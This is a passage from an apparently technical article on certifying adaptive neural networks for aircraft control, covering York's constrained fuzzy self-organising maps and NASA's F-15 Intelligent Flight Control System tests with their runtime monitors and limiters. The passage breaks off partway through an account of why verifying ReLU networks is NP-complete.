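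Kurd, Kelly and Austin prefer product arguments. They criticise a set of requirements for certifying neural networks that Austin himself had written with Bedford and Morgan in 1996. Many of the requirements dealt with managing the team or with formal methods for writing the code, and Kurd, Kelly and Austin found no clear reasoning about how any of this made the network's behaviour safer. In the 2007 paper, they also criticise an earlier development lifecycle for requiring a complete specification at the start and for focusing more on memory and timing than on what the network learns.

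The case for product arguments is stronger for learned components than for ordinary software, because good coding practice can't improve badly trained prototypes. But developers still need records of how they collected the training data, since gaps in the data don't show in the finished map. Kurd and Kelly accepted in 2003 that product and process arguments may have to be closely combined, and that formal languages might reduce coding mistakes. The 2007 paper, however, calls process arguments generally weak and says that standards were moving towards excluding them. This hasn't happened for airliners, where development assurance still grades the rigour of the work.

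### Rules that apply to a degree

The York researchers needed a network that people could understand so that they could make product arguments about it. They chose the fuzzy self-organising map, which Vuorimaa had described in 1994. In *Using fuzzy self-organising maps for safety critical systems*, Kurd and Kelly (2007) added safety constraints to the map and called the result a "safety critical artificial neural network", or SCANN.

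In an ordinary map, the nearest prototype alone determines the answer. Each unit of a fuzzy map is an if-then rule, and several rules can apply at once, to different degrees. A membership function sets the degree to which a reading meets a rule's condition, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (fully). If a rule has several conditions, the software combines their degrees into the rule's firing strength, commonly by multiplying them or taking the smallest.

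Two invented rules for a fuel valve show how this works. Rule A applies when the pilot demands a compressor speed of about 70 per cent, and it outputs a valve opening of 20 per cent. Rule B applies at about 90 per cent and outputs an opening of 30 per cent. Each membership function is a triangle that equals 1 at the rule's centre and falls to 0 at 20 percentage points either side, so A covers speeds from 50 to 90 per cent and B covers 70 to 110 per cent.

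The output is a normalised average of the rule outputs:

output = Σ f_i·y_i / Σ f_i

where f_i is how strongly rule i fires and y_i is its output. At a demanded speed of 85 per cent, A fires at 0.25 and B at 0.75, so the output is (0.25 × 20 + 0.75 × 30) / 1 = 27.5.

| Speed demanded (%) | A fires at | B fires at | Valve opening (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 1 | 0 | 20 |
| 80 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 25 |
| 85 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 27.5 |
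| 90 | 0 | 1 | 30 |
| 100 | 0 | 0.5 | 30 |
| 115 | 0 | 0 | undefined |

Between 70 and 90 per cent the valve opens smoothly, whereas an ordinary map would jump from 20 to 30 halfway. The average also stays within the range of the rule outputs. Every y_i is at least 20 and no f_i is negative, so the top of the fraction is at least 20 times the bottom, and the result is at least 20. By the same reasoning, these rules can't open the valve beyond 30 per cent, whatever the combination of readings.

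The proof depends on dividing by the total firing strength. Suppose the membership functions were wider and the rules fired at 0.5 and 0.9. Without the division, the output would be 0.5 × 20 + 0.9 × 30 = 37, which is outside the range. Dividing by 1.4 brings it to about 26.4.

The proof also assumes that each rule has a constant output. In a common variant, the Takagi–Sugeno system, a rule's output can be a formula. If B's output were 30 plus half a point for every per cent of speed above 90, it would reach 39.5 at a speed of 109 per cent. The engineer would then need to limit the formula's value wherever the rule can fire.

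### When no rule fires

At a demanded speed of 115 per cent, neither rule fires and the formula becomes zero divided by zero. Many processors then return a special value, "not a number". Any test of whether this value exceeds a limit is false, so a check such as "is the opening above 35?" would let it through. Substituting zero would close the fuel valve and stop the engine, as would adding a tiny constant to the denominator. Holding the last good output is usually safer for a fraction of a second, but after that the system needs a proper fallback.

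Developers can prevent gaps by proving that at least one rule fires at every point in the operational domain. With several inputs, the proof must cover their combinations, not just each input separately. Suppose one rule covers high speed in cold air and another covers medium speed in hot air. Together they cover both speeds and both temperatures, but neither fires at high speed in hot air. Bell-shaped membership functions, which never reach zero, would close such gaps, but the map would then also produce outputs for absurd inputs, as the outer cells of an ordinary map do.

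Gaps can also make the output jump. If training narrowed both triangles until A covered 60 to 80 per cent and B covered 80 to 100, only A would fire at 79.9 and the output would be 20. At 80.1, only B would fire and the output would be 30. Each rule's strength is only 0.01 at these points, but after dividing by the total strength, the active rule alone determines the valve output.

### Keeping learning inside limits

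Kurd and Kelly derive the limits on a SCANN from hazard analysis done before the map enters service. One technique in their 2003 paper uses guide words to prompt analysts to consider each way a function could go wrong. For the fuel valve, analysts might ask what happens if the output is too high, too low, late or missing. Too little fuel could put out the flame, and too much during acceleration could cause a surge, a violent disturbance of the airflow that can cut thrust or destroy the engine.

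Suppose the analysts conclude that rule A's output must stay between 18 and 22 and rule B's between 27 and 32. The engine then wears, and at a demanded speed of 85 per cent it needs a valve opening of 36 per cent instead of 27.5. A typical learning algorithm changes each rule's output in proportion to the error and to how strongly the rule fired. With a learning rate of 0.5, A's output rises from 20 to about 21.1. B's would rise from 30 to about 33.2, but the software limits it to 32. The new opening is about 29.3 per cent.

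A short proof shows that this learning respects the limits. Each rule output starts within its limits, and the software cuts back any update that would take it outside them, so it stays within them however long the learning lasts. Since no output can fall below 18 or rise above 32, the valve opening can't either. The proof needs no convergence theorem and no assumption about the data, so it avoids most of the difficulties of proving properties of training.

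The safety constraints limit performance. However long this map learns, its output at 85 per cent cannot exceed 0.25 × 22 + 0.75 × 32 = 29.5, and the worn engine needs 36. Kurd and Kelly discussed this trade-off between safety and performance in 2003. One of their examples is a network that, like a frozen map, is not allowed to learn in service.

Limits on the rule outputs aren't enough, because learning may also move the membership functions. In the example of the narrowed triangles, both outputs stayed within their limits but the valve still jumped. The analysts could require A to extend up to 85 per cent speed or higher and B to extend down to 75 per cent or lower. The change from one rule to the other would then span at least ten percentage points of speed.

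### A lifecycle in the shape of a W

Kurd, Kelly and Austin also set out when to do the hazard analysis. Their lifecycle goes from readable rules down to the network and back up twice, so its diagram is shaped like a W.

1. Experts write down what they know as rules, which may be incomplete or wrong. Analysts list the hazards, work out how the rules could contribute to them and identify the most critical rules. Software then inserts the rules into the network.
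2. During "dynamic learning", the network adjusts the rules and can add new ones. Between rounds of training, analysts extract the rules and look for hazards. They correct a dangerous rule by hand or prepare more training data for it.
3. After this learning, software extracts the rules again. The analysts now decide how far each rule may safely change in future.
4. Software inserts the rules a second time, together with these limits. "Static learning" can then tune the numbers but not the structure, and it can continue in service.
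5. Engineers can extract the rules at any time to see what the map has learned, for example about changes in its surroundings.

The York lifecycle turns the analysts' conditions into parameters of the network, so they still apply after training, whereas Elsarrar's rule insertion lost the expert's limits. Fixing the structure before service also prevents two faults in the table above, because the map can't add rules and so won't exceed its memory or slow down as it learns.

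Most of the safety case depends on the third step, in which the analysts judge changes that haven't happened yet. The difficulty varies with the type of network. In an earlier York design based on logical rules, learning could add, remove or reverse a condition, so the analysts would have to consider each possible change. In a fuzzy map the rules change by degrees, and the analysts can set a range for each number.

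### The gas-turbine study

*Using Safety Critical Artificial Neural Networks in Gas Turbine Aero-Engine Control* (Kurd and Kelly, 2005) applies this lifecycle to the SCANN for a jet engine. Kurd and Kelly ran the SCANN in an engine model with their own simulation tool. They report that it can adapt to changes such as engine degradation and offers "extra cost efficiency over conventional approaches".

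Fuzzy rules had already worked in simulated engine control. *Fuzzy Scheduling Control of a Gas Turbine Aero-Engine* (Chipperfield, Bica and Fleming, 2002) used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly varies and selects candidate designs, to find good rules. *Establishing a Framework for Dynamic Risk Management in 'Intelligent' Aero-Engine Control* (Kurd, Kelly and colleagues, 2009) reports that fuzzy rules performed better than conventional schedules, for instance in maximising thrust. But the method worked only at the design stage and gave little or no assurance that the controller would avoid hazards such as a jump in its output.

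The 2009 paper, which gives the most detail about the engine, uses a computer model of a Rolls-Royce Spey with separate controllers for the fuel flow, the angle of the inlet guide vanes (which direct air into the compressor) and the area of the exhaust nozzle. The engineer can add wear and actuator faults to the model. In normal operation, the controllers must keep the turbine blades at or below 813°C, the jet pipe at or below 833°C and both compressors at least 6.6 per cent away from surge.

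A simulation is a reasonable first test of whether a constrained map can still learn something useful, but it can include only the kinds of wear that someone has modelled. The limits on the map are also no better than the hazard analysis that produced them.

### How much "certified learning" covers

The summary of Kurd and Kelly's 2007 paper says that the SCANN "allows certified learning and generalisation for high criticality roles". "Certified" here doesn't mean certified by an authority. The summary also says, more modestly, that the design "enables analytical certification arguments".

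Those arguments cover the limits but not the accuracy of what the map learns. In the fuel valve example, the opening at 85 per cent can drift between 24.75 and 29.5 without breaking a limit, so if 27.5 was correct, learning can move the opening away from it. Under the criterion on learning, a valid output should not "become flawed", and the limits ensure this only if every value between them is safe. The maps on two engines of the same aircraft could also learn differently, leaving their valves up to 4.75 points apart when the pilot demands equal thrust.

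Keeping an output within limits doesn't guarantee that the engine stays within limits. On a worn turbine, a permitted valve opening might still overheat the blades. This problem is common in fuzzy control. *Smooth compositions enhance safety of the fuzzy systems* (2024) says that engineers still lack an effective way to assure that a system under fuzzy control meets its safety specifications as it moves from state to state.

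Kurd and Kelly themselves raised the most serious objections. In 2009, they and three new co-authors wrote that fixed limits may "instantly become invalid" in unexpected conditions, such as when an aircraft needs maximum thrust to avoid a collision.

| Objective | Normal operation | Avoiding a collision |
|---|---|---|
| Margin before surge, each compressor | At least 6.6% | At least 1% |
| Turbine blade temperature | At most 813°C | At most 1,730°C |

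No single set of limits suits both ordinary flight and emergencies. A controller that always applied the normal limits would protect the engine but might lose the aircraft in an emergency, while one that always applied the emergency limits would risk surge and would ruin the turbine blades in ordinary flight.

The 2009 paper also acknowledges that it is impractical for safety engineers to determine such limits when a controller has several inputs, a finding it credits to Kurd's own 2005 doctoral thesis. Suppose each input has three ranges (low, medium and high) and there is a rule for every combination. With one input there are three rules, each with a centre, a width and an output. Each of these numbers needs a lower and an upper limit, so engineers must justify 18 limits. With four inputs there are 81 rules with nine numbers each (a centre and a width for every input, plus an output), which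 makes 1,458 limits. A map that places rules only where it has data would need fewer.

The limits also depend on one another, because a rule's safe width depends on how far its neighbours extend. Kurd and colleagues add that engineers can't analyse each adaptive controller on its own. A fuel flow that is safe with the nozzle wide open may cause a surge if the nozzle controller has learned to keep the nozzle nearly closed.

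These concessions narrow the claim considerably. If a controller has one or two inputs and well-understood operating conditions, engineers can probably set sound limits and prove that learning stays within them, but such a controller is also the easiest to build without learning.

### Letting the limits change in flight

Kurd and colleagues' remedy is dynamic risk management, in which the control system revises its own limits while the engine is running. It estimates the current risks, predicts how they will develop, and uses both to derive a "safety policy" that ranks the dangers and assigns objectives to the controllers. If a collision is imminent, for example, the policy might prioritise thrust over blade temperature. In the paper's worked example of this case, the surge margin is allowed to fall as low as 0.5 per cent, even lower than in the table.

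A genetic algorithm then searches for controller settings that meet the policy, starting from a stored catalogue of emergencies and solutions. It searches for the settings of all the controllers together, because separate solutions could conflict. The system tests each candidate on a detailed engine model and rejects any that wouldn't reduce the risk enough. It blends the old settings into the new ones, since a sudden switch could, for example, open the nozzle too fast and damage it. Each solution has a limited life, after which the system needs a new one.

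Kurd and colleagues use "unexpected" to describe conditions that analysts can imagine but that shouldn't occur, such as severe overheating of the blades despite regular maintenance. The safety argument relies on a list of known hazards that is meant to be complete. The list may gain entries in service, but the argument doesn't cover hazards that nobody foresaw.

Dynamic risk management addresses the right problem, but it gives an authority much more to certify than fixed limits do. With fixed limits, the authority has to trust the hazard analysis and a few lines of code that enforce it. Dynamic risk management also requires trust in the sensors, risk predictions, policy generator, search and engine model, all of which have to work correctly within seconds. Kurd and colleagues acknowledge that an error in the sensors or the model could make matters worse. For instance, a false collision warning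 might remove the protection against overheating when the blades need it.

The engine model is the weakest point. A small change in the real engine can make the model inaccurate, so Kurd and colleagues suggest that machine learning could keep adjusting the model in flight. The check on one learning component would then depend on another, which would also have to be certified. Kurd and colleagues conclude that "much work remains for a complete solution".

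### Uptake

No authority is known to have approved a SCANN or dynamic risk management, and no engine is known to fly with either. A Rolls-Royce specialist advised the 2009 project on engines, but British public research money funded the work.

The wider field did not come to regard the problem as solved either. Hessami and Sutherland (2019), in *Potential Methods to Enhance Safety within Neural Network Based Systems*, wrote that proving neural networks acceptably safe in such roles was "considered impossible in the current state of the art". Brown (2025), in *Safe Integration of Machine Learning in Aircraft Platforms*, still calls regulatory approval "a formidable task for any applicant".

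Researchers at the University of York are still working on controllers that must adapt outside their planned conditions. The university's *Research papers* for 2026 include the preprint "Formally Guaranteed Control Adaptation for ODD-Resilient Autonomous Systems". ODD stands for operational design domain, another name for the operational domain.

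## NASA's F-15 tests of a map that learned in flight

The York researchers tested their map only in simulation. In the summer of 2003, NASA flew a related network, the dynamic cell structure, on a piloted F-15, and the network kept learning during the flights. The aircraft recorded the network's output but didn't pass it to the flight controls. In 2006, NASA let neural networks influence the controls, but those networks weren't maps.

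The Intelligent Flight Control System programme aimed to help pilots keep control after a failure or combat damage. NASA's fact sheet *Intelligent Flight Control System* (2002) also lists procedures for verifying and validating flight-critical learning software among the programme's objectives.

### Four parts and an uncorrected mistake

A flight controller uses numbers called stability and control derivatives, which describe how strongly the aircraft responds to its controls. One derivative gives the change in pitching moment (the turning force that raises or lowers the nose) for each degree of angle of attack, the angle at which the aircraft meets the air. Another gives the change for each degree of movement of the stabilators, the horizontal tail surfaces. A jammed or missing surface changes these numbers, and a controller that still uses the old ones will command the wrong movements.

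The first version of NASA's system had four parts.

1. A pre-trained network, fixed before flight, supplied 26 derivatives based on wind-tunnel data.
2. A parameter estimator worked out the actual derivatives from the aircraft's recent movements.
3. The dynamic cell structure learned the differences between the estimates and the pre-trained values, and stored them by flight condition.
4. A control law used the derivatives to work out how to move the control surfaces so that the aircraft would respond like a reference model with good handling.

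In the full design, the control law would use the sum

derivative = pre-trained value + learned correction

For example, if the pre-trained value is 0.0040 and the estimator produces 0.0065, the map stores a correction of 0.0025. When the aircraft returns to a similar speed and angle of attack, the map supplies that correction even if the estimator has no valid value then.

Hageman, Smith and Stachowiak (2003) explain in *Integration of Online Parameter Identification and Neural Network for In-Flight Adaptive Control* that the estimator used only the last ten seconds of data and became erratic in smooth flight, when the controls hardly move. The map therefore learned only from estimates that passed four tests. Two limited the likely error, one required enough movement, and one required the estimate to stay good for a set time.

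The estimator covered only 13 of the 26 derivatives, because several control surfaces move together in ordinary flying and their effects are hard to separate. The other 13 kept their pre-trained values, and errors in them could distort the estimates.

Some of the fixed network's pre-trained values were wrong because it had been trained on data for an F-15 with square engine nozzles, while the test aircraft had round ones. NASA first flew the network in 1999, on 15 flights. Pilots noticed poorer handling in pitch, but the team found the mistake only after the flights. *Selected Flight Test Results for Online Learning Neural Network-Based Flight Control System* (Williams-Hayes, 2004) reports that when the programme resumed in 2001, the team deliberately left the network unchanged to see whether the estimator and the map could find and correct the error.

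### Two learning rules

Jorgensen (1997), in *Direct Adaptive Aircraft Control Using Dynamic Cell Structure Neural Networks*, had developed the map for the F-15 and tested it in simulations that included a locked stabilator, a sensor failure and turbulence. For each valid example v, the network finds the best-matching unit b and the second-closest prototype s. A Kohonen rule then moves the prototypes. Its basic form is

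w_b ← w_b + ε_b·(v − w_b)

w_j ← w_j + ε_n·(v − w_j) for every prototype j linked to b

The step sizes ε_b and ε_n lie between 0 and 1, and ε_n is much smaller than ε_b. NASA's version also used the error each prototype had accumulated, to try to spread the error evenly.

A Hebbian rule sets the links. It takes its name from the psychologist Donald Hebb, who proposed that connections grow stronger between nerve cells that are active together. In the network, the two closest prototypes count as active together:

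C_bs ← 1

C_bj ← α·C_bj for the other links of b

Here C_bj is the strength of the link between b and j, and α is a forgetting factor slightly below 1. The network deletes a link once its strength falls below a threshold.

Suppose the only reading is the Mach number (speed relative to that of sound), and the prototype at 0.70 is linked to those at 0.60 and 0.80. The step sizes are 0.1 for the best-matching unit and 0.01 for its neighbours, and α is 0.9. An example at 0.74 moves the best-matching unit from 0.70 to 0.704 and its neighbours to 0.6014 and 0.7994. The link to the 0.80 prototype gets a strength of 1. If the link to the 0.60 prototype starts at 0.5, it drops to 0.45, and on the 16th such example it falls below a threshold of 0.1 and disappears.

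The network also adds prototypes where its error stays high, so even its size can change in flight.

The general-purpose algorithm needed several changes before NASA could fly it. Training was slow when one network held all 26 corrections, and corrections for different axes interfered with one another. Hageman and colleagues split the network into five, one for each of the three turning moments, one for the side force and one for the normal force. They usually scaled the inputs so that Mach number had the most influence, followed by angle of attack.

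They also found that the recalled correction sometimes jumped because the best-matching unit was a prototype that had barely been trained and was still near zero. They removed the jumps by copying the first valid correction to every untrained prototype. However, this means a correction measured at Mach 0.75 also applies at Mach 0.95 until the network learns a better one there.

### What the flights showed

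Williams-Hayes analysed a 15-second automatic manoeuvre at Mach 0.75 and 20,000 feet, which moved the control surfaces at different frequencies so that the estimator could separate their effects. The map added no correction to the pre-trained value until the estimator produced its first valid estimate, after about four seconds. The map then followed the estimator, with less fluctuation.

The table shows the average corrections that the estimator found in two runs of the manoeuvre.

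| Derivative | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|
| Pitching moment, due to angle of attack | 0.0025 | 0.0024 |
| Pitching moment, due to stabilators | 0.0014 | 0.0013 |
| Vertical force, due to angle of attack | 0.0017 | 0.0030 |
| Vertical force, due to stabilators | −0.0012 | −0.0006 |

The corrections for pitching moment were nearly the same in both runs, while those for vertical force differed by a factor of about two. The correction in the first row changed the pre-trained value by more than 50 per cent. The team had expected the nozzle mistake to affect pitching moment most, so these results are good evidence that the estimator had detected the mistake.

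The evidence for better handling comes from simulation. Test pilots rate handling on the Cooper-Harper scale, from 1 (best) to 10, where ratings of 1 to 3 are Level 1 and 4 to 6 are Level 2. When Williams-Hayes added the corrections to the simulator, the predicted handling in pitch improved from Level 2 to Level 1. But these corrections were averages of the estimator's valid output, not values recalled by the map, so the result is stronger evidence about the estimator than about the map.

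Hageman and colleagues tested the map with its output connected to the controller in a piloted simulation. When they altered the simulated aerodynamics, the aircraft stopped following the pilot's pitch commands closely. They then switched on learning, and after the pilot moved the stick and pedals back and forth once in each axis, the aircraft followed a pitch command very well. They planned to connect the map to the controls in later flights, but the published flight results with a learning network connected to the controls are for the other type of network.

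### Testing one network and flying another

When a network keeps learning online, proofs about a frozen map soon go out of date, as do the rules that Darrah and colleagues extracted from this network. In one of Hageman and colleagues' simulations, a network that started untrained had 19 prototypes and 68 links within six minutes. After learning from recorded flight data, it had 22 prototypes and 70 links. An engineer who inspected the network before such a flight would have seen almost none of the prototypes and links it had at landing.

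In *Towards the verification and validation of online learning systems*, Mili, Jiang and colleagues argue that traditional testing and proof cannot certify such systems because these methods rely on assumptions that online learning breaks. The most basic assumption is that a component will behave in service as it did in the test. NASA's software could restore a saved network before each flight, but the network could still change as it learned during the flight.

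Testing the learning process instead cannot feasibly cover every case. A ten-second flight with 20 records a second produces 200 records. Even if each record could take only two values, there would be about 10^60 possible sequences, and the order of the records affects what the network learns.

In principle, the aircraft could repeat some of the proofs for a frozen map after each update, since the calculations are small. But if a proof failed in flight, the aircraft would need something safe to switch to.

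Researchers at West Virginia University therefore developed runtime monitors, which are separate functions that check a component during operation and can reject its output or switch it off. The researchers worked on how to tell whether the learning is settling, whether the incoming data are normal, and how far to trust each output.

### Checking that the learning settles

A Lyapunov function measures how far a system is from a settled state. It is zero in that state and positive everywhere else, and it must never grow as the system runs. If it always falls towards zero, the system must approach the settled state.

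Suppose one prototype value w learns a correction x, and each update closes half the gap. A suitable function is V = (x − w)². If w starts at 0 and x stays at 1, V falls from 1 to 0.25 to 0.0625 and continues towards zero. If a failure then changes x to 3 when w has almost reached 1, V jumps to about 4, then falls to about 1, 0.25 and 0.06 as the network learns the new value.

Yerramalla (2005), in *Stability monitoring and analysis of online learning neural networks*, proved that learning in a dynamic cell structure settles within a bounded time if the data don't vary. This is compatible with Erwin and colleagues' proof that Kohonen's rule doesn't follow the gradient of any single error function, because the updates only have to lower a Lyapunov function, not follow its gradient.

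The data do vary in flight, most of all after a failure, when the network has the most to learn. For this case the researchers built a monitor that calculates Lyapunov-like functions while the network learns. In *An Approach to V&V of Embedded Adaptive Systems*, Liu, Yerramalla and colleagues tested four such functions on data from an F-15 simulator. The functions compare distances within the network with distances in the data, and together they cover both learning rules.

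Each test lasted ten seconds and produced 20 records a second, with a failure halfway through. In one test the left stabilator stuck at +3 degrees, and in the other the right aileron, a control surface on the wing, lost half its area. The functions spiked at both failures. After the stabilator failure they returned nearly to zero within about 50 records, or 2.5 seconds. The network took longer to adapt to the damaged aileron.

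Liu and colleagues advise against relying on the network's output until the functions settle, but the pilot may most need help in the first seconds after a failure. The tests covered only one of the five networks and only two failures. Yerramalla later measured the trade-off between catching unstable learning and avoiding false alarms, and derived a way to predict the settling time from the size of a disturbance. In the example with V, a gap of 2 takes eight updates to fall below 0.01.

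A network can also converge on a wrong value. If the new value of 3 comes from a faulty sensor and the true value is still 1, V falls to zero in the same way. The monitor shows a short spike and then nothing unusual, while the network supplies a correction three times too large. Yerramalla therefore treats stability only as a "heuristic measure of correctness".

Stable learning also does not guarantee a stable aircraft. The proof assumes that the data are independent of the network's output, but once that output reaches the controls, it changes how the aircraft moves and therefore what the network learns next. A proof for the whole system would have to include the controller and the airframe. The 2003 flights could not test this feedback because the network's output did not reach the controls.

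### A boundary around normal flight

Failures are too varied to list in advance, so Liu and colleagues described normal flight instead and treated anything else as suspicious. Their method, support vector data description, begins with the smallest sphere that contains all the normal records. If a is the centre and R the radius, it makes R² as small as possible while keeping

‖x_i − a‖² ≤ R² for every normal record x_i

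A plain sphere is often too generous. If the only normal readings are 0 and 10, it runs from 0 to 10 and accepts a reading of 5, although nothing like it has ever occurred. The method therefore replaces ordinary distance with a measure of similarity:

K(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖² / s²)

This equals 1 for identical records and falls towards 0 as they move apart, at a rate set by s. The squared distance from a new record z to the centre becomes

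1 − 2Σ β_i·K(z, x_i) + Σ β_i·β_j·K(x_i, x_j)

where the second sum runs over all pairs. The weights β_i are never negative and add up to 1. Most are zero, so only the records on the boundary matter.

If the normal readings are 0 and 10, each has a weight of one half. With s set to 2, the squared distance is 0.50 for both normal readings, 0.72 for a reading of 1 and 1.50 for a reading of 5. A threshold of 0.8 therefore accepts the reading of 1 and rejects the 5. Liu and colleagues note that such thresholds need enough testing in each application.

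The researchers drew their boundary from 40 seconds of normal simulated flight (800 records). In both failure tests, the highest novelty scores came after the failure. Records for the damaged aileron lay further outside the boundary than those for the stuck stabilator, as one would expect from the more serious failure. But 40 seconds can cover only a small part of normal flying, so a healthy aircraft in a new flight condition could also fall outside the boundary. The tests don't show how often that would happen.

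Deciding what to do with an unusual record is harder than detecting it. The network is meant to learn to handle failures, so the monitor can't block every unusual record, but if it blocks none, the network also learns from gusts and sensor noise. Liu, Cukic, Fuller and colleagues (2006), in *Monitoring techniques for an online neuro-adaptive controller*, separate passing disturbances from failures by how unusual the data are and how long they stay that way. The drawback is a delay, because the network can't start learning about a failure until the monitor has recognised it.

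### How far to trust each output

The validity index is a confidence measure for each output of the network. Liu (2005), in *Validating a neural network-based online adaptive system*, calculated it from statistics that the network collects as it learns. In tests with NASA's system, the index showed where the network fitted poorly because it had little data or had not learned enough.

Suppose the corrections in each of two cells have a standard deviation of 0.002. If the first cell's average comes from 400 examples and the second's from four, their standard errors (the typical errors of the averages) are 0.0001 and 0.001. A controller could use this difference to rely less on the second cell, but it can't get the difference from the map's output alone.

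*Monitoring techniques for an online neuro-adaptive controller* recommends the index for networks that buffer records before training on them. The stability monitors are sensitive to rapid changes, so they suit networks that learn from each record as it arrives. Schumann and Liu (2006) present the index together with a similar confidence level for the sigma-pi networks that NASA flew later.

Liu, Cukic, Fuller and colleagues conclude that no single aspect of an adaptive system is likely to show reliably that it is working correctly. Combining the three checks helps, but all three can miss the same fault. If an airflow sensor is slightly bent, its readings may stay within the normal boundary, the learning may settle and every cell may contain plenty of consistent examples, so all three checks can pass while the network learns the wrong corrections. Catching the fault requires independent information,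 such as readings from a second sensor of a different design.

### Limiting a network that moves the controls

For the second version of the system, NASA replaced the estimator and the map with three sigma-pi networks, one each for pitch, roll and yaw. Each network outputs a weighted sum of its inputs, which include the control commands and the errors in the aircraft's response, and has no prototypes or cells. According to *Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project* (Bosworth and Williams-Hayes, 2007), the weights changed only when an error exceeded a dead zone, which the designers set at 120 per cent of the errors seen in moderately aggressive simulated manoeuvres. The designers also limited the size of the weights.

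A Lyapunov proof showed that the networks' weights and the tracking error would stay bounded. But the proof couldn't cover a faulty computer, and the networks ran on a single processor without a backup, whereas the main flight controls had four channels. In *Implementation of an Adaptive Controller System from Concept to Flight Test*, Larson, Burken and colleagues considered the worst case to be a hardover, a false command that rapidly moves a control surface to an extreme and holds it there.

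The system already had a monitor that returned the aircraft to its conventional controls if a measurement, such as acceleration, exceeded a limit. In simulation, Larson and colleagues inserted a false command to pitch up. The monitor tripped at 6 g, but the aircraft's momentum carried it to about 10.5 g. With a false roll command, the monitor didn't trip because the sideways acceleration never reached its limit. The pilots had asked that switching off the networks never change the acceleration by more than 2 g vertically or 0.5 g sideways.

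The solution was a floating limiter, which checks the network's command before the aircraft has time to respond.

1. The limiter places a window around the command. Inside the window, the command may change as fast as the control surfaces can move.
2. The window drifts slowly to keep the command at its centre.
3. If the command reaches the edge of the window, the limiter holds it there, so it can grow only as fast as the window drifts. The network stops learning and a timer starts.
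4. If the command stays at the edge too long, or goes beyond a fixed outer limit, the aircraft returns to its conventional controls.

For pitch, the listed settings include a window size of 52 degrees per second squared, an outer limit of 300 and a timer of 0.1 seconds. With the stabilator stuck in its normal position, the window drifts at first by 50 per second. Suppose the window extends from -52 to 52 and a false command jumps to 250. The limiter passes on 52, which rises to no more than 57 before the system disconnects a tenth of a second later.

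In the simulated hardover tests, the limiter held the excursion to about 2.3 g. In another simulation, with a failure in the canards (small wings ahead of the main ones), a hardover led to 11 g without the limiter and 2.5 g with it. The predicted load on the forward fuselage exceeded 200 per cent of its design limit without the limiter and stayed well below 80 per cent with it. To look for points in a manoeuvre when a hardover would be especially dangerous, the team repeated the simulation with the hardover starting half a second later each time, which took 40 runs for a 20-second manoeuvre.

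The limiter is much easier to check than the networks, because its protection doesn't depend on how they learned. But a false command that grows by 40 per second would stay inside the drifting window and take 7.5 seconds to reach the outer limit, so another monitor or the pilot would have to catch it. Another weakness is that the engineers chose the drift rates according to the type and size of the failure. This worked in tests because they inserted the failures themselves, but nobody would know which settings to use for an aircraft with unexpected damage.

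### Mixed results in flight

*Development and Flight Testing of a Neural Network Based Flight Control System*, by Bomben, Smolka and colleagues, reports that in flight the limiter caused no false disconnections with normal piloting and a few with aggressive flying. The networks did less well. In one task, two pilots had to bring a gunsight onto another aircraft in a 3 g turn with the left stabilator stuck. The table gives their ratings for this task and for pilot-induced oscillation, in which the pilot's corrections get out of step with the aircraft and keep it swinging. Lower ratings are better for both, and pilot B's ratings are for pitch only.

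| Pilot | Stabilator stuck at | Task rating, learning off | Task rating, learning on | Oscillation, learning off | Oscillation, learning on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Normal position | 5 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| A | 4 degrees away | 5 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| B | Normal position | 4 | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| B | 2 degrees away | 2 | 5 | 2 | 4 |

Learning improved the task rating in three of the four cases and worsened the oscillation in three. In formation flight, Bosworth and Williams-Hayes found that learning generally improved the response in pitch but made the aircraft tend to oscillate in roll. A bound on the network's weights and tracking error doesn't rule out such oscillations, because they also depend on how the pilot reacts.

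Bomben and colleagues add that the system needed a lot of tuning to perform well throughout its permitted range. They acknowledge that this "contradicts the promise of robustness for the unforeseen failure". The pilots also got used to flying with the simulated failures, which made the networks' contribution harder to judge.

### Approval for research and for civil use

NASA approved these flights for research, and that approval is much narrower than civil certification. The networks operated only below the speed of sound and between 15,000 and 35,000 feet. The pilots trained for the tests, control room staff confirmed each setting, and the team excluded manoeuvres predicted to cause excessive loads. If anything went wrong, the aircraft could return to its conventional controls.

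Switching back to the conventional controls protected the pilot because the software only simulated the failures and the F-15 itself was undamaged. After real damage, those controls might not be able to fly the aircraft. In a 2002 fact sheet, NASA called a fixed control system "virtually worthless" after a major failure. Being able to switch off the network is therefore a much weaker safety argument in the emergencies for which NASA designed the system than in a test. A civil applicant would need evidence that the network itself makes such emergencies safer, including those caused by failures that nobody has simulated.

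NASA went on to test an improved set of adaptive networks. Larson and colleagues report that in a flight with a simulated stabilator failure, the aircraft's response closely matched the simulation. This supports using simulation to prepare such tests, but only for failures that engineers know how to model. Civil practice has advanced much less. *A Systems Theoretic Framework for Online Machine Learning with an Empirical Application* (2025), a Virginia Tech dissertation, still finds few or no frameworks for designing and applying systems that learn in service.

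## Verifying feed-forward and deep neural networks

A feed-forward network passes its inputs through successive layers of simple units. Like the networks that moved the F-15's controls and most networks that engineers use today, it has no prototypes or cells. Feed-forward networks are often more accurate than self-organising maps, particularly on images, but proving their properties takes much more work.

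### How on-off choices multiply the cases

The most common unit is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU. It multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and a constant, and replaces a negative total with zero:

ReLU(z) = max(0, z)

A unit is on if its total z is positive and off otherwise. For any fixed pattern of on and off units, the network is a single linear formula, so a linear programme like those for the map can check each pattern. The difficulty is the number of patterns, which can reach 2^100, or about 10^30, in a network with 100 units. A map with 100 prototypes has only 100 cells, so 100 linear programmes cover it.

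We can't expect better algorithms to remove this difficulty altogether, because deciding whether any input in a region breaks a requirement is NP-complete for ReLU networks. A proposed input is quick to check, but a fast method that always found one if it existed would also give fast solutions to thousands of other problems for which nobody knows a fast method.

The proof turns logic puzzles into networks. One such puzzle, 3-SAT, asks whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of clauses such as "a or not b or c". If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, one unit can test this clause:

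ReLU(1 − a − (1 − b) − c)

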